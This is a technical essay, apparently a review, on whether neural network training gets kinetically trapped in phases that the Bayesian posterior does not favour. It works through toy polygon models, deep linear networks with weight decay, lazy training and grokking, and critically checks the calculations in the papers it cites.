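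Training transitions lower the loss, so if the constants are equal, the free energies cross only if the LLC rises. The hypothesis would fail if training jumped to a phase with lower loss, a lower LLC and a lower constant, because the posterior would prefer that phase at every n and the jump would have no antecedent. If a run passes through several phases in the same order as the posterior, and the constants are equal, each step must lower the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the step before. Moving from 4⁺ to 5 lowers the loss by about 0.018 per unit, and moving from 5 to 5⁺ lowers it by 0.005, as required.

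Chen and colleagues compared the free-energy curves for every transition they listed and found likely antecedents for all but two. Those two involve very degenerate 4-gons, and their curves would cross at small n, where minor errors in the LLC or the constants determine the result. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward). It predicts plateaus in regret separated by sudden drops, with the LLC rising at each drop.

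The hypothesis claims only that transitions in training have antecedents in the posterior, so the missing step from 5 to 6 doesn't count against it. It also doesn't claim that a run follows the posterior's ranking of phases at the sample size in use, and the step from 5 to 5⁺ went against that ranking. By the formula, the pentagon has the lower free energy until n reaches about 1,590, or about 3,500 with the half. The sampler also found more pentagons than 5⁺-gons at n = 1,000. Yet SGD, training on 1,000 examples, moved from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. This transition has an antecedent, but it lowered the loss while raising the free energy.

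### Is the pentagon a trap?

At n = 1,000 the posterior favours the hexagon, but training has reached the pentagon and has not been observed to go further. That fits kinetic trapping, but the evidence is limited. Of the plotted runs that started from the noisy 4-gon, four reached the pentagon. Even if each had a 50% chance of going on to the hexagon in the time allowed, there would be about a 6% chance that none did. The 400 runs provide more opportunities to observe this transition, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of them entered the pentagon or how long they stayed.

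The starting points also limit the conclusion. Most training starts from small random weights, which resemble neither a noisy 4-gon nor a posterior sample at n = 100. Ordinary runs might reach the hexagon without passing through the pentagon. For runs that do reach the pentagon, the experiments don't show whether leaving it would take ten times as many steps or a million times as many.

Chen and colleagues proved that the loss curves upwards in every direction from the 5⁺-gon except rotation, so every path from it to the hexagon must cross an energy barrier, whose height is unknown.

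The case for a barrier is weaker for the plain pentagon. If the unused arrow stays at zero while its bias rises, the loss doesn't change until the bias reaches zero. At a small positive bias β, the loss changes by (−3β + 18β²)/18, which falls steadily until β = 1/12, where the network becomes a 5⁺-gon. So at least one path out of the pentagon never increases the loss, although it leads to the 5⁺-gon and not to the hexagon. Whether another such path leads to the hexagon is an open question.

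SGD may still be unable to use such an exit. While the sixth output is zero on every example and the sixth arrow is short, the gradient for the arrow and its bias is exactly zero on every batch, so there is no gradient noise in these directions either. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias stay fixed unless weight decay or something else changes them. The runs that moved from 5 to 5⁺ had presumably arrived near the edge of the flat region, where the sixth output could still be positive.

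*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes the same effect in loss landscapes with only two weights. The loss is zero all along a line, and one point on the line is more degenerate than the rest, so the posterior concentrates there as n grows. When the loss curved upwards on either side of the line, noise pushed SGD off it and the slope carried the weights towards the favoured point in a zigzag. When the loss was flatter on both sides, with zero curvature in every direction on the line, SGD stayed wherever it had reached the line for the rest of the run, even though no barrier separated it from the favoured point.

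If SGD is stuck at the pentagon in this way, the thermal escape law makes the wrong prediction. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch would shorten the time needed to cross an energy barrier, but it would do little for an unused feature that receives no gradient, unless the other five feature vectors moved far enough to give it one. Adding noise directly to the weights would help because it would let the unused bias drift.

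Measuring the barrier or running some of the general tests for metastability would distinguish between these explanations. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 networks of this kind for 4,500 iterations to test waiting times, but the results were inconclusive. The paper left for future work a method for estimating the barriers.

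## Deep linear networks with weight decay: hysteresis and waiting times

A deep linear network is simple enough that we can calculate its barriers by hand, whereas nobody has measured the barrier between the pentagon and the hexagon. It passes its input through several weight matrices with nothing non-linear in between, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is still non-linear, because the weights multiply one another. With weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights), a network of three or more layers can get stuck ignoring a pattern that it would do better to learn.

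### Two stable states for each direction

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and one direction in the input predicts one direction in the output with strength η. The network responds along this direction with strength s, and without a penalty the best response is s = η. In a three-layer network s is the product of three layer strengths, and weight decay with coefficient β costs β/2 times the sum of their squares. The cheapest way to produce s is to make all three equal to s^(1/3). Up to a constant, the loss for this direction is then

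ℓ(s) = ½(s − η)² + (3β/2) s^(2/3)

Raising the strength of each layer in a three-layer network from 0 to a small value a lowers the misfit by about ηa³ but raises the penalty by (3β/2)a². For small a the penalty increase is larger, so the unlearned state is a local minimum for every positive β. In a two-layer network the misfit falls by ηa² and the penalty rises by βa². Learning therefore lowers the total loss from the first step when β is below η and never lowers it when β is above η, so there is no trap.

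Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved a version of this contrast for networks with one output. As weight decay increases, a network with one hidden layer gradually loses what it has learned, while a network with two or more hidden layers loses it in a jump. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to several outputs. When the covariances of the data are suitably aligned, the loss splits into one term like ℓ(s) for each direction. The local minima are the states in which the network has learned the k strongest directions for some number k, called the rank. A state in which the network has learned a weaker direction but not a stronger one is a saddle.

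Setting the slope of ℓ to zero gives

s − η + β s^(−1/3) = 0, or β = (η − s) s^(1/3)

The right-hand side of the second form is zero at s = 0, peaks at s = η/4 and returns to zero at s = η. If β is below the peak, there are two solutions. The larger is the learned state and the smaller is the top of the barrier that separates it from the unlearned one. The height of the peak is the critical strength, above which no learned state exists:

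β_c = 3(η/4)^(4/3)

The learned state stops being the better one before it disappears. Requiring ℓ(s) = ℓ(0) along with the stationarity condition gives s = η/2, and so the two states have equal loss at

β* = (η/2)^(4/3)

A theorem in Kamber and Parhi (2026), *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, on when the best solution is zero, gives the same value once its penalty is matched to this one. At depth 3, β* is always 84% of β_c. For η = 0.8, where the unlearned state has a loss of 0.320, the landscape changes as follows:

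| β | Learned s | Learned loss | Barrier to learning | Barrier to unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.557 | 0.233 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 (β*) | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.320 | 0.343 | 0.340 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 (β_c) | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0 |

This produces hysteresis, meaning that the final state depends on whether β rose or fell to its current value. If β rises slowly from zero, the direction stays learned up to 0.351 and then drops to zero. If β then falls, the direction is not relearned at 0.351 or at 0.295, because the unlearned state is still a local minimum. Without noise, the network stays unlearned at every positive β.

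Ziyin and Ueda note that the penalised loss is also the negative log posterior for a Gaussian prior on the weights, so its minimum is the most probable weight setting. They call the minimum loss a free energy, which is correct in the zero-temperature limit they take. With finite data, a phase's probability also depends on its volume in weight space, so the most probable weight setting need not lie in the most probable phase.

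### Waiting times in a trapped network

Ersoy and Wiesner used this landscape to trap networks on purpose. Their networks had three layers, with two inputs, two outputs and hidden layers of width 10. (They report 170 weights, but these widths give 140.) The data had 512 examples and two directions to learn, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They trained with β = 0.32, a learning rate of 0.08 and a batch size of 64, and ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

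Networks that started from random weights learned both directions in about 10 epochs. The second experiment started from a network that had lost the weaker direction under stronger weight decay. At β = 0.32 it stayed at rank 1 for about 5,500 epochs and then moved abruptly to rank 2. A network that started at rank 0 took more than 7,000 epochs to reach rank 1 and more than 10,000 in total to reach rank 2.

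They then varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 and measured how long networks took to leave rank 1. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991). The slope gave an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but the barrier they calculated from the loss was only 0.003. They conclude that SGD noise carries the network over an energy barrier, and propose this as an explanation of grokking, the long delay before some networks generalise.

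With the same data and settings, the delay was either 10 or 5,500 epochs depending on the starting state, which is strong evidence of history dependence. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is much weaker.

### Which state was favoured?

Ersoy and Wiesner call rank 2 the global minimum at β = 0.32 because 0.32 is below β_c. But it is above β*. For the weaker direction, the unlearned state has a loss of 0.320 and the learned state about 0.340, so the escape from rank 1 went uphill overall. (The stronger direction is different: its β* is 0.345, so learning it does lower the loss.)

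This is easy to miss because the paper prints two versions of the loss. In equation 1, the penalty for a three-layer network is (β/2)s^(2/3), a third of the one derived above. Equation 10, in the appendix, has the full penalty and agrees with the paper's stationarity condition. The experiments also support the full penalty. When the researchers varied β, the two transitions appeared at 0.36 and 0.42, close to the predicted 0.351 and 0.411. With the smaller penalty, they would have appeared near 1.05 and 1.23. The claim still fails after allowing for sampling error in the data, because 84% of the measured 0.36 is 0.302, which is below 0.32.

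One figure caption gives β as 0.03 instead of the 0.32 given in both the main text and the appendix. With β at 0.03, the learned state would have a much lower loss than the unlearned state, but the barrier out of the unlearned state would be only about 0.00002.

The accompanying sweep is also described in two ways, once with β rising and once with β falling. Only a rising sweep fits the theory, because a falling one should not produce jumps at β_c.

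If the noise in the outputs has unit variance, rank 2 has more posterior mass even though rank 1 has lower loss. Ladewig and colleagues count the directions in which the loss stays flat around each minimum, which for these widths gives 18 at rank 1 and 34 at rank 2. With 140 weights, that leaves 122 and 106 curved directions, and λ is half of each, or 61 and 53. The difference in loss favours rank 1 by 512 × 0.0196, or about 10 nats, while the difference in λ favours rank 2 by 8 log 512, or about 50 nats.

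The formula therefore favours rank 2 by 40 nats, but it is crude here because many curvatures are small. A Gaussian estimate that includes the curvatures and the sizes of the two sets of minima reduces the lead to about 15 nats, which still gives odds of millions to one. So at β = 0.32 the most probable single network has learned one direction, but most of the posterior mass is on networks that have learned both.

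So the escape may have gone towards the Bayes-favoured phase, but not for the reason given. True thermal noise at a temperature of 1/512 would drive a network to rank 2 because rank 2 has the larger volume. At lower temperatures the difference in loss matters more, and the preference eventually reverses. There is less reason to expect SGD to respond to volume, because in the approximation of Mori and colleagues its noise vanishes along the flat directions that supply that volume.

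### What the slope can measure

The calculated barrier of 0.003 is also wrong. Ersoy and Wiesner place the top of the barrier at s = 0.41, but at β = 0.32 and η = 0.8 their stationarity condition has solutions only at about s = 0.093 and s = 0.343. The top of the barrier is at the first of these, and its height above the unlearned state is 0.028. The measured barrier of 0.15 is therefore about 5 times the calculated one, rather than 50 times.

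They explain the discrepancy by arguing that the other directions in weight space add to the effective barrier, because the loss curves differently at the minimum and at the pass. This conflicts with the thermal law. In the versions that Berglund reviews, the curvatures enter only through the factor C in front of the exponential, which does not depend on the temperature T. They therefore shift the line in an Arrhenius plot, which shows the logarithm of the escape time against 1/T, without changing its slope. Ersoy and Wiesner write the correction as T multiplied by a sum over curvatures, which makes it look like part of the barrier. But the barrier is divided by T in the exponent of the escape time, so the T in the correction cancels and leaves a constant.

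The temperature scale is a more plausible source of the discrepancy. They used the total variance of the gradients to estimate the temperature for a given ratio of learning rate to batch size. If the noise along the escape route were a fifth of what they assumed, a barrier of 0.028 would look like one of 0.14. This is a guess, because the noise along that route has not been measured. And if the noise strength changes with the loss, as Mori and colleagues argue, the slope doesn't measure a difference in loss at all.

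General theory leads us to expect exponential waiting times, which would give the straight line in the plot. For instance, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the time to reach the global minimum, and both grow exponentially with the inverse of the learning rate. But the plot has only five learning rates and one batch size. Even without a barrier, a network needs ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate, and on these five learning rates that slowdown alone would give a line with R² = 0.91. The reported 0.991 is better, but it is much weaker evidence for a barrier than it looks. Varying the batch size would have been a stronger test.

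### Jumps that go only one way

A theorem about very similar networks implies that escapes like these should not happen. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied deep linear networks trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, with SGD drawing one known entry at a time. They proved that, for small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD always has some chance of jumping from a higher rank to a lower one but no chance of jumping back.

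The one-direction picture shows why. If each layer has strength a, the gradient on each layer, including its random part, is proportional to the product of the other two layers' strengths, a². Weight decay pulls the layer towards zero in proportion to a. Once a is small enough, weight decay outweighs the gradient on every possible batch, so no sequence of batches can rebuild the direction. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) describe a more general form of this trap in *Stochastic Collapse*. In networks with common activation functions, a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all exactly zero stays at zero whatever the batch size or learning rate.

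Downward jumps depend on a different kind of chance event. If SGD draws entries from only a few columns of the matrix for long enough, weight decay erases what the network had learned about the others. Wang and Jacot give a tiny lower bound on the probability of this. In a 2 × 2 problem with weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, it takes a streak of roughly 50 draws, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. They concede that the average wait can be "absurdly large".

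In practice some jumps came much sooner. In one run with those settings, a three-layer network dropped from rank 2 to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Copies taken before the jump and trained further with gentler settings got the missing entry wrong, while copies taken afterwards got it right. On a harder version of the problem, all five networks with four layers jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three layers did.

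Here the less complex state is the one that solves the task, so noise improves the result. But if training continues long enough, the theorem predicts that the rank will fall to 1 even when the correct answer needs a higher rank. How often SGD visits a minimum then depends on the minimum's rank, not on its loss as the thermal picture predicts.

### Can both results hold?

Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps from rank 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, the direction that the theorem rules out. This does not strictly contradict the theorem, which covers matrix completion, while their task was regression on Gaussian data. The theorem also requires "small enough" weight decay and learning rate, without a stated bound, and β = 0.32 may be too large. But Wang and Jacot expect the one-way result to extend to ordinary squared-error training.

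The local argument still applies. With β = 0.32 and a learning rate of 0.08, weight decay shrinks an unlearned direction by about 2.6% per step. At 8 steps per epoch, it shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴⁵ over 500 epochs, unless rounding error interferes first. To cross the barrier, the strength in each layer would have to climb back to about 0.45. Ordinary mini-batch noise has nothing left to amplify, so it is hard to see how it could cause an escape after 5,500 epochs. Either something else was disturbing the weights or the runs differed from their description.

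Noise added directly to the weights would remove the difficulty, as it would for the pentagon's unused feature. Ziyin and Ueda started networks at zero and trained them with added Gaussian noise. With two or more hidden layers, the loss rose slowly and then fell steeply, as expected when a network climbs out of a local minimum. The thermal law can therefore be right for noise that is equally strong everywhere, and the one-way theorem for noise that comes only from the choice of examples.

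Another experiment by Ersoy and Wiesner probably involves no escape over a barrier. To imitate grokking more closely, they trained a rank-1 network on only 25 examples with β = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply. But the stated batch size was 64, larger than the training set, so unless they drew examples with replacement, every batch contained all the data and there was no mini-batch noise.

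The barrier at this β is also very small, about 10⁻⁸ for a direction of strength 0.8. If the starting network retained a strength of about 0.01 in each layer, it would already be past the barrier, and plain gradient descent would need about 1,500 steps to learn the direction. That matches the observed delay without any noise, and would mean the run was descending slowly throughout the delay.

A cleaner test would start from the same rank-1 networks at β = 0.2, where rank 2 has both lower loss and greater posterior mass. One group would train with mini-batch noise alone and another with a little Gaussian noise added to the weights. If the one-way argument applies, the first group will stay at rank 1 however long it trains, while the second will escape after a waiting time that depends on the strength of the added noise.

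## Large initial weights: networks that fit the data without learning features

Ersoy and Wiesner put their networks into a poor state on purpose, but a network can also end up in one because its initial weights are large. It then fits the training data by changing each weight very slightly, and its hidden units still detect much the same random patterns as at the start. Theorists call this lazy training, in contrast to feature learning, in which the hidden units change to suit the task. Lazy networks often generalise badly, and some of them switch to feature learning long after they have fitted the data. Lazy training counts as kinetic trapping only if the posterior favours feature learning, and in very wide networks the posterior can be lazy too.

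### How a network becomes lazy

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant α.

A model with one weight shows why. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target output of 1. With α = 1, the weight has to move to 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to w rises by 41%, from 2 to 2.83. With α = 100, the weight only has to move to 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%, so the model is almost linear in w over that range.

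With many weights, the straight line becomes

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the starting point. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) is a fixed list of numbers for each input x, and these numbers serve as the input's features. Training only decides how to weight them. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on the other. In the lazy regime this kernel keeps its initial value. If the loss is squared error and the model can fit the data, gradient descent then finds the fit that needs the smallest total movement of the weights.

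Chizat and colleagues proved that this movement shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α if the initial output stays near zero. In a ReLU network with three weight matrices and no biases, doubling every initial weight is equivalent to multiplying α by eight. The effect of width depends on how the output is scaled. A network that sums m hidden units and divides the total by √m becomes lazy as m grows, but one that divides by m does not.

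On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 image classifier reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with α = 10⁷. However, the lazy version reached only 61.0% on its training images, so it had not fitted the data, and slow optimisation must account for some of the gap. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, made a cleaner comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because all their networks reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were at most twice the standard size and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times the standard size. Training only the output layer, which cannot learn features, gave a test error of 2.7%.

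### A diagonal network with two inputs

Woodworth and colleagues also solved a case in which the starting scale alone picks the solution. Each input has its own pair of weights:

f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

The network can only compute a linear function, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every weight starts at α, so every coefficient starts at zero. When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

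Suppose there is one training example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2. The coefficients (1, 0) fit it using only one input. The coefficients (0.8, 0.4) also fit it and have the smallest sum of squares, so they are the minimum-norm solution. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially, and with very small steps the coefficients follow

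βᵢ = 2α² sinh(s xᵢ)

where s is the same for both inputs and increases until the example fits. Solving for s gives:

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

With large α, the network fits the example while sinh is still nearly linear, so the coefficients stay in proportion to the inputs. With small α, the weights have to grow to many times their initial size, and the coefficient of the larger input becomes disproportionately large.

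In this example β₂ ends up close to α. If the inputs were 1 and 0.9 and the target were 1, β₂ would end up close to α^0.2, and getting it below 0.01 would take a starting weight α of about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that a moderately large α is enough to reach the minimum-norm solution, but the sparse one can require an exponentially small α. A tiny α also makes training slow, because the weights start near zero, which is a saddle point of the loss.

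The difference matters most when few inputs are relevant. If r of d coefficients are non-zero, the sparse solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of d. With r = 5 and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, that is about 35 examples against 1,000.

### Starting scale and delayed generalisation

The diagonal network stops changing as soon as it fits the data, but other networks keep changing, and some show the long delay of grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced such delays by multiplying the standard initial weights by a constant factor.

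| Task | Factor | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating another network, 100 examples | 0.5 | 0, 0.03 or 1 | Generalised early |
| The same | 2 | 0 | Did not generalise in 100,000 steps |
| The same | 2 | 0.03 to 1 | Time to generalise inversely proportional to weight decay |
| Film reviews, 1,000 examples | 6 | 1 | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise near 1,000 |
| Properties of molecules, 200 examples | 3 | 0 | Test loss dropped near 10,000 steps |

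They propose that solutions that generalise have a typical weight norm. A network that starts at a larger norm fits the data quickly, and weight decay then shrinks it at a constant percentage rate. The wait is therefore

t ≈ log(initial norm / target norm) / weight decay

On MNIST, with 1,000 images and a factor of 9, this inverse relationship held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. With less weight decay, the networks generalised sooner than predicted. The molecule network had no weight decay at all, so something else must have moved it. The film-review result is weaker evidence about scale because the comparison run at standard scale also had no weight decay.

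*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay in grokking for networks that start with weights of scale α and train with a small weight decay λ. The weight norm shrinks as αe^(−λt), but the direction of the weights barely changes, because a small change in direction is enough to fit the data while the norm is large. The network therefore stays at the solution given by its initial kernel. Once the norm has fallen to order 1, at about t = (1/λ) log α, small changes in direction are no longer enough and the features have to change. The paper proves that this transition is sharp in the limit of large α.

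One of their experiments trained a network on 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table. With α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1, the network fitted those entries in about 10 steps. The kernel solution fills every unseen entry with zero, and the test loss fell only after about a million steps. The formula gives log 10 / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1), or about 230,000 steps, which is within an order of magnitude of the observed time.

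They also trained a diagonal network with 100,000 inputs, of which three mattered, on 256 examples. Test accuracy stayed low and then jumped to 100%. The initial norm was 128, or only 0.29 for each of the 200,000 weights. With so many weights, the network can fit the data by changing each one slightly, even if they start small.

The late solution can generalise worse than the early one. When Lyu and colleagues chose labels that suited the kernel solution, the same kind of network reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. In both experiments, weight decay moved the network towards solutions with smaller weights, which a Gaussian prior makes more probable. Test accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate which solution the posterior favours.

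### Is it the weight norm or the laziness?

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found delayed generalisation in networks trained without weight decay, whose weight norm rose during training. They propose that large weights delay generalisation by making the network lazy.

The main task was to predict the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one hidden direction. A network with a fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For sample sizes in between, the lazy solution fits the training data but fails on new data. In one run, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting a linear function, and fell only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, when the weights began to line up with the hidden direction.

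They then varied the output scale α directly, adjusting the learning rate to keep the speed of early training the same. Larger α lengthened the delay and smaller α removed it. Varying α had the same effect on the MNIST task of Liu and colleagues, with the initial weight norm unchanged, and on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. These results are strong evidence that laziness can control the delay, and that the delay doesn't require a falling weight norm.

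*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points to several models with fixed features that also generalise late, so a delay alone does not prove that a network has changed from lazy training to feature learning. To show that feature learning caused the improvement, an experimenter has to measure the kernel and find that it changes at the right time. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

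### Keeping large networks out of the lazy regime

Making a network wider can make its training lazier. The standard scheme uses one learning rate for every layer. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that this rate must fall in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable, and that the hidden features of a very wide network then hardly move.

The usual remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to width, so that the change in the features neither vanishes nor blows up as the network grows. It also saves money, because developers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have validated this reuse on transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters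 and studied it on models with up to 10 billion.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP's learning-rate transfer helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports disagreement about whether a learning rate also carries over to deeper networks. μP also ensures only that features change during training, not that the network reaches the phase the posterior favours.

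### When the posterior is lazy too

The posterior of a very wide network may not favour learned features. Suppose a network has m hidden units, divides their summed output by √m, and has a standard normal prior on every weight. Each unit then contributes only about 1/√m to the output. For one unit to produce the prediction alone, its output weight would have to be about √m standard deviations from zero, which lowers the log prior probability by m/2 nats, or 5,000 nats for 10,000 units. Shifting all the units slightly towards the task also lowers it by an amount proportional to m. The benefit of learning features is at most n times the drop in loss, where n is the number of training examples. This limit doesn't grow with m, so in a wide enough network the reduction in log prior probability outweighs the benefit.

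In the infinite limit, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes how feature learning then disappears and Bayesian inference reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. Lazy training also amounts to fixed-kernel regression, so it doesn't learn features either.

If each input to the diagonal network has k pairs of weights instead of one, and the sum over pairs is divided by √k, the central limit theorem makes the prior on each coefficient Gaussian as k grows. For the example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2, the posterior mean is then (0.8, 0.4), the same solution that training finds from large initial weights.

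With a single pair per input, the prior on each coefficient has a sharp peak at zero. If each weight has a prior variance of 0.1, the posterior holds about seven times as much mass within 0.05 of β₂ = 0 as within 0.05 of β₂ = 0.4. So a run that ends at (0.8, 0.4) has missed the region the posterior favours in the narrow network, but not in the infinitely wide one.

The agreement is not always this exact. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that gradient descent with added noise and weight decay converges to the Gaussian-process posterior, whereas training all the layers without noise gives the predictions of a different kernel, plus a term that depends on the initial weights.

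The Gaussian limit also depends on the prior and the scaling. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría, 2023) studies priors with unbounded variance, which lead to a different limit. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) keeps learned features at infinite width by strengthening the likelihood in step with the prior, which amounts to copying the labels many times. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) keeps them by rescaling the loss and the output. Anyone claiming that a wide lazy network is trapped therefore has to state which prior and scaling they assume.

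### No path, a slow path or nothing to miss

A lazy network can fail to learn features for three reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) also distinguish which solution is preferred from when training reaches it. They give formulas for the local learning coefficient (LLC) of lazy and feature-learning solutions to modular addition.

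When the narrow diagonal network starts at α = 10 without weight decay, it stops at (0.8, 0.4), although the posterior favours β₂ near zero. Every solution on the way to (1, 0) also has zero loss, so there is no barrier to cross, but there is no slope to follow either. As with the pentagon's unused feature, mini-batch noise cannot move the weights, but noise added directly to them could. Chizat and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, a lazy network with too few weights to fit the data converges to a strict local minimum, where any small change to the weights raises the loss, even though weights further away may have a lower loss.

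Weight decay adds the missing slope along the line of solutions from (0.8, 0.4) to (1, 0). The smallest possible penalty falls all the way along this line, so the network can drift slowly to the sparse solution. The drift takes a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, as expected of slow descent rather than escape over a barrier. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), an optimiser that rescales the gradient using curvature shortened the delay on MNIST with enlarged initial weights. The shorter delay also suggests slow descent, although the final accuracy was lower.

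The MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues were probably trapped, if the prior has the standard starting scale. They had about 200,000 weights, each starting at nine times its usual size. Under a Gaussian prior of standard width, weights that large have a free energy about 7.5 million nats higher than weights of the usual size, and a better fit to 1,000 images cannot offset that difference. A prior nine times as wide would instead favour the large weights by about 340,000 nats, and a run whose weights stayed large would not be trapped.

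**No preference to miss.** Infinitely wide networks with standard scaling are one example, and too much weight decay can produce another. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model with one informative input of strength ε and many random inputs that it can use to memorise. The weights on the random inputs settle quickly, while the coefficient on the informative one grows over a time of order 1/ε, even without weight decay. At the minimum of the penalised loss, that coefficient is

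θ = 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if this is negative

where q is the share of the label variation that the random inputs cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 random inputs, q is about 0.1. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, θ is about 0.9 and the model generalises. For ε = 0.01 and the same λ, θ is about zero. The model still memorises as much as it can, but training it for longer would not help, because ignoring the informative input is now the global minimum.

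Lazy training led to worse test scores in the CIFAR-10 networks of Chizat and colleagues and the MNIST networks of Woodworth and colleagues, but neither group estimated the posterior mass of the lazy and feature-learning solutions. It is therefore still unknown whether those networks were trapped.

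## Modular addition: long memorisation before a preferred general solution

For modular addition, researchers have tried to measure which solution has more posterior mass and how long training takes to reach it. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and give the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 53, for example, 30 + 40 gives 17, and there are 53² = 2,809 possible pairs. The network trains on some of these pairs, and researchers test it on the rest.

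Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training pairs and getting held-out pairs right. In the first experiments, on arithmetic modulo 97, networks fitted the training pairs in about 1,000 steps but still failed on almost all the held-out pairs. They got those right only after about a million steps, as Kozyrev (2025) recounts in *How to explain grokking*. By then the networks had arranged the numbers roughly in a circle, so that adding a number meant moving a fixed distance around it.

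### Which solution the posterior favours

The number of training examples n stays fixed during a run, so the posterior does not change. If it favours the general solution at the end, it favoured it from the first step. When the memorising and general solutions both fit the training pairs almost perfectly, their nL terms are nearly equal, and the ranking depends on λ log n and the constants. With 40% of the pairs at p = 53, n is 1,123 and log n is about 7. A general solution whose λ was lower by 10 would lead by about 70 nats, or about 10³⁰ to one.

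Intuitively, the general solution should have a lower λ because it produces every answer from the same few adjustments to the weights, whereas memorisation depends on many separate ones. More of the weights can therefore vary without changing the answers.

Cullen and colleagues tried to make this exact for networks with K hidden units that square their inputs:

memorising: ½p(2p − 1) ≤ λ ≤ ½pK

general: λ = ½K(3p − 1)

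The memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen, so only the pK output weights can count. In the general formula, each hidden unit contributes its 2p input weights and p output weights, minus one. The formula subtracts one because doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising solution has λ between 2,783 and 27,136, and the general solution has λ = 80,896. Taken at face value, these formulas favour memorisation, the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues argue. They allow for a general solution that effectively uses fewer distinct units, each of which adds 79 to λ. Its λ would then be below the whole memorising range with 35 or fewer units, and above the whole range with more than 343. But they found that the estimated LLC of trained networks rose in proportion to K, and they argue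 that a wide network is not just a small one with spare units.

The two formulas are also not directly comparable, because one leaves out the hidden weights and the other includes them. And 80,896 is too high for this task, because the loss depends on the weights only through 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers. At an ordinary point in the set of solutions, λ cannot exceed half of that, or about 74,439.

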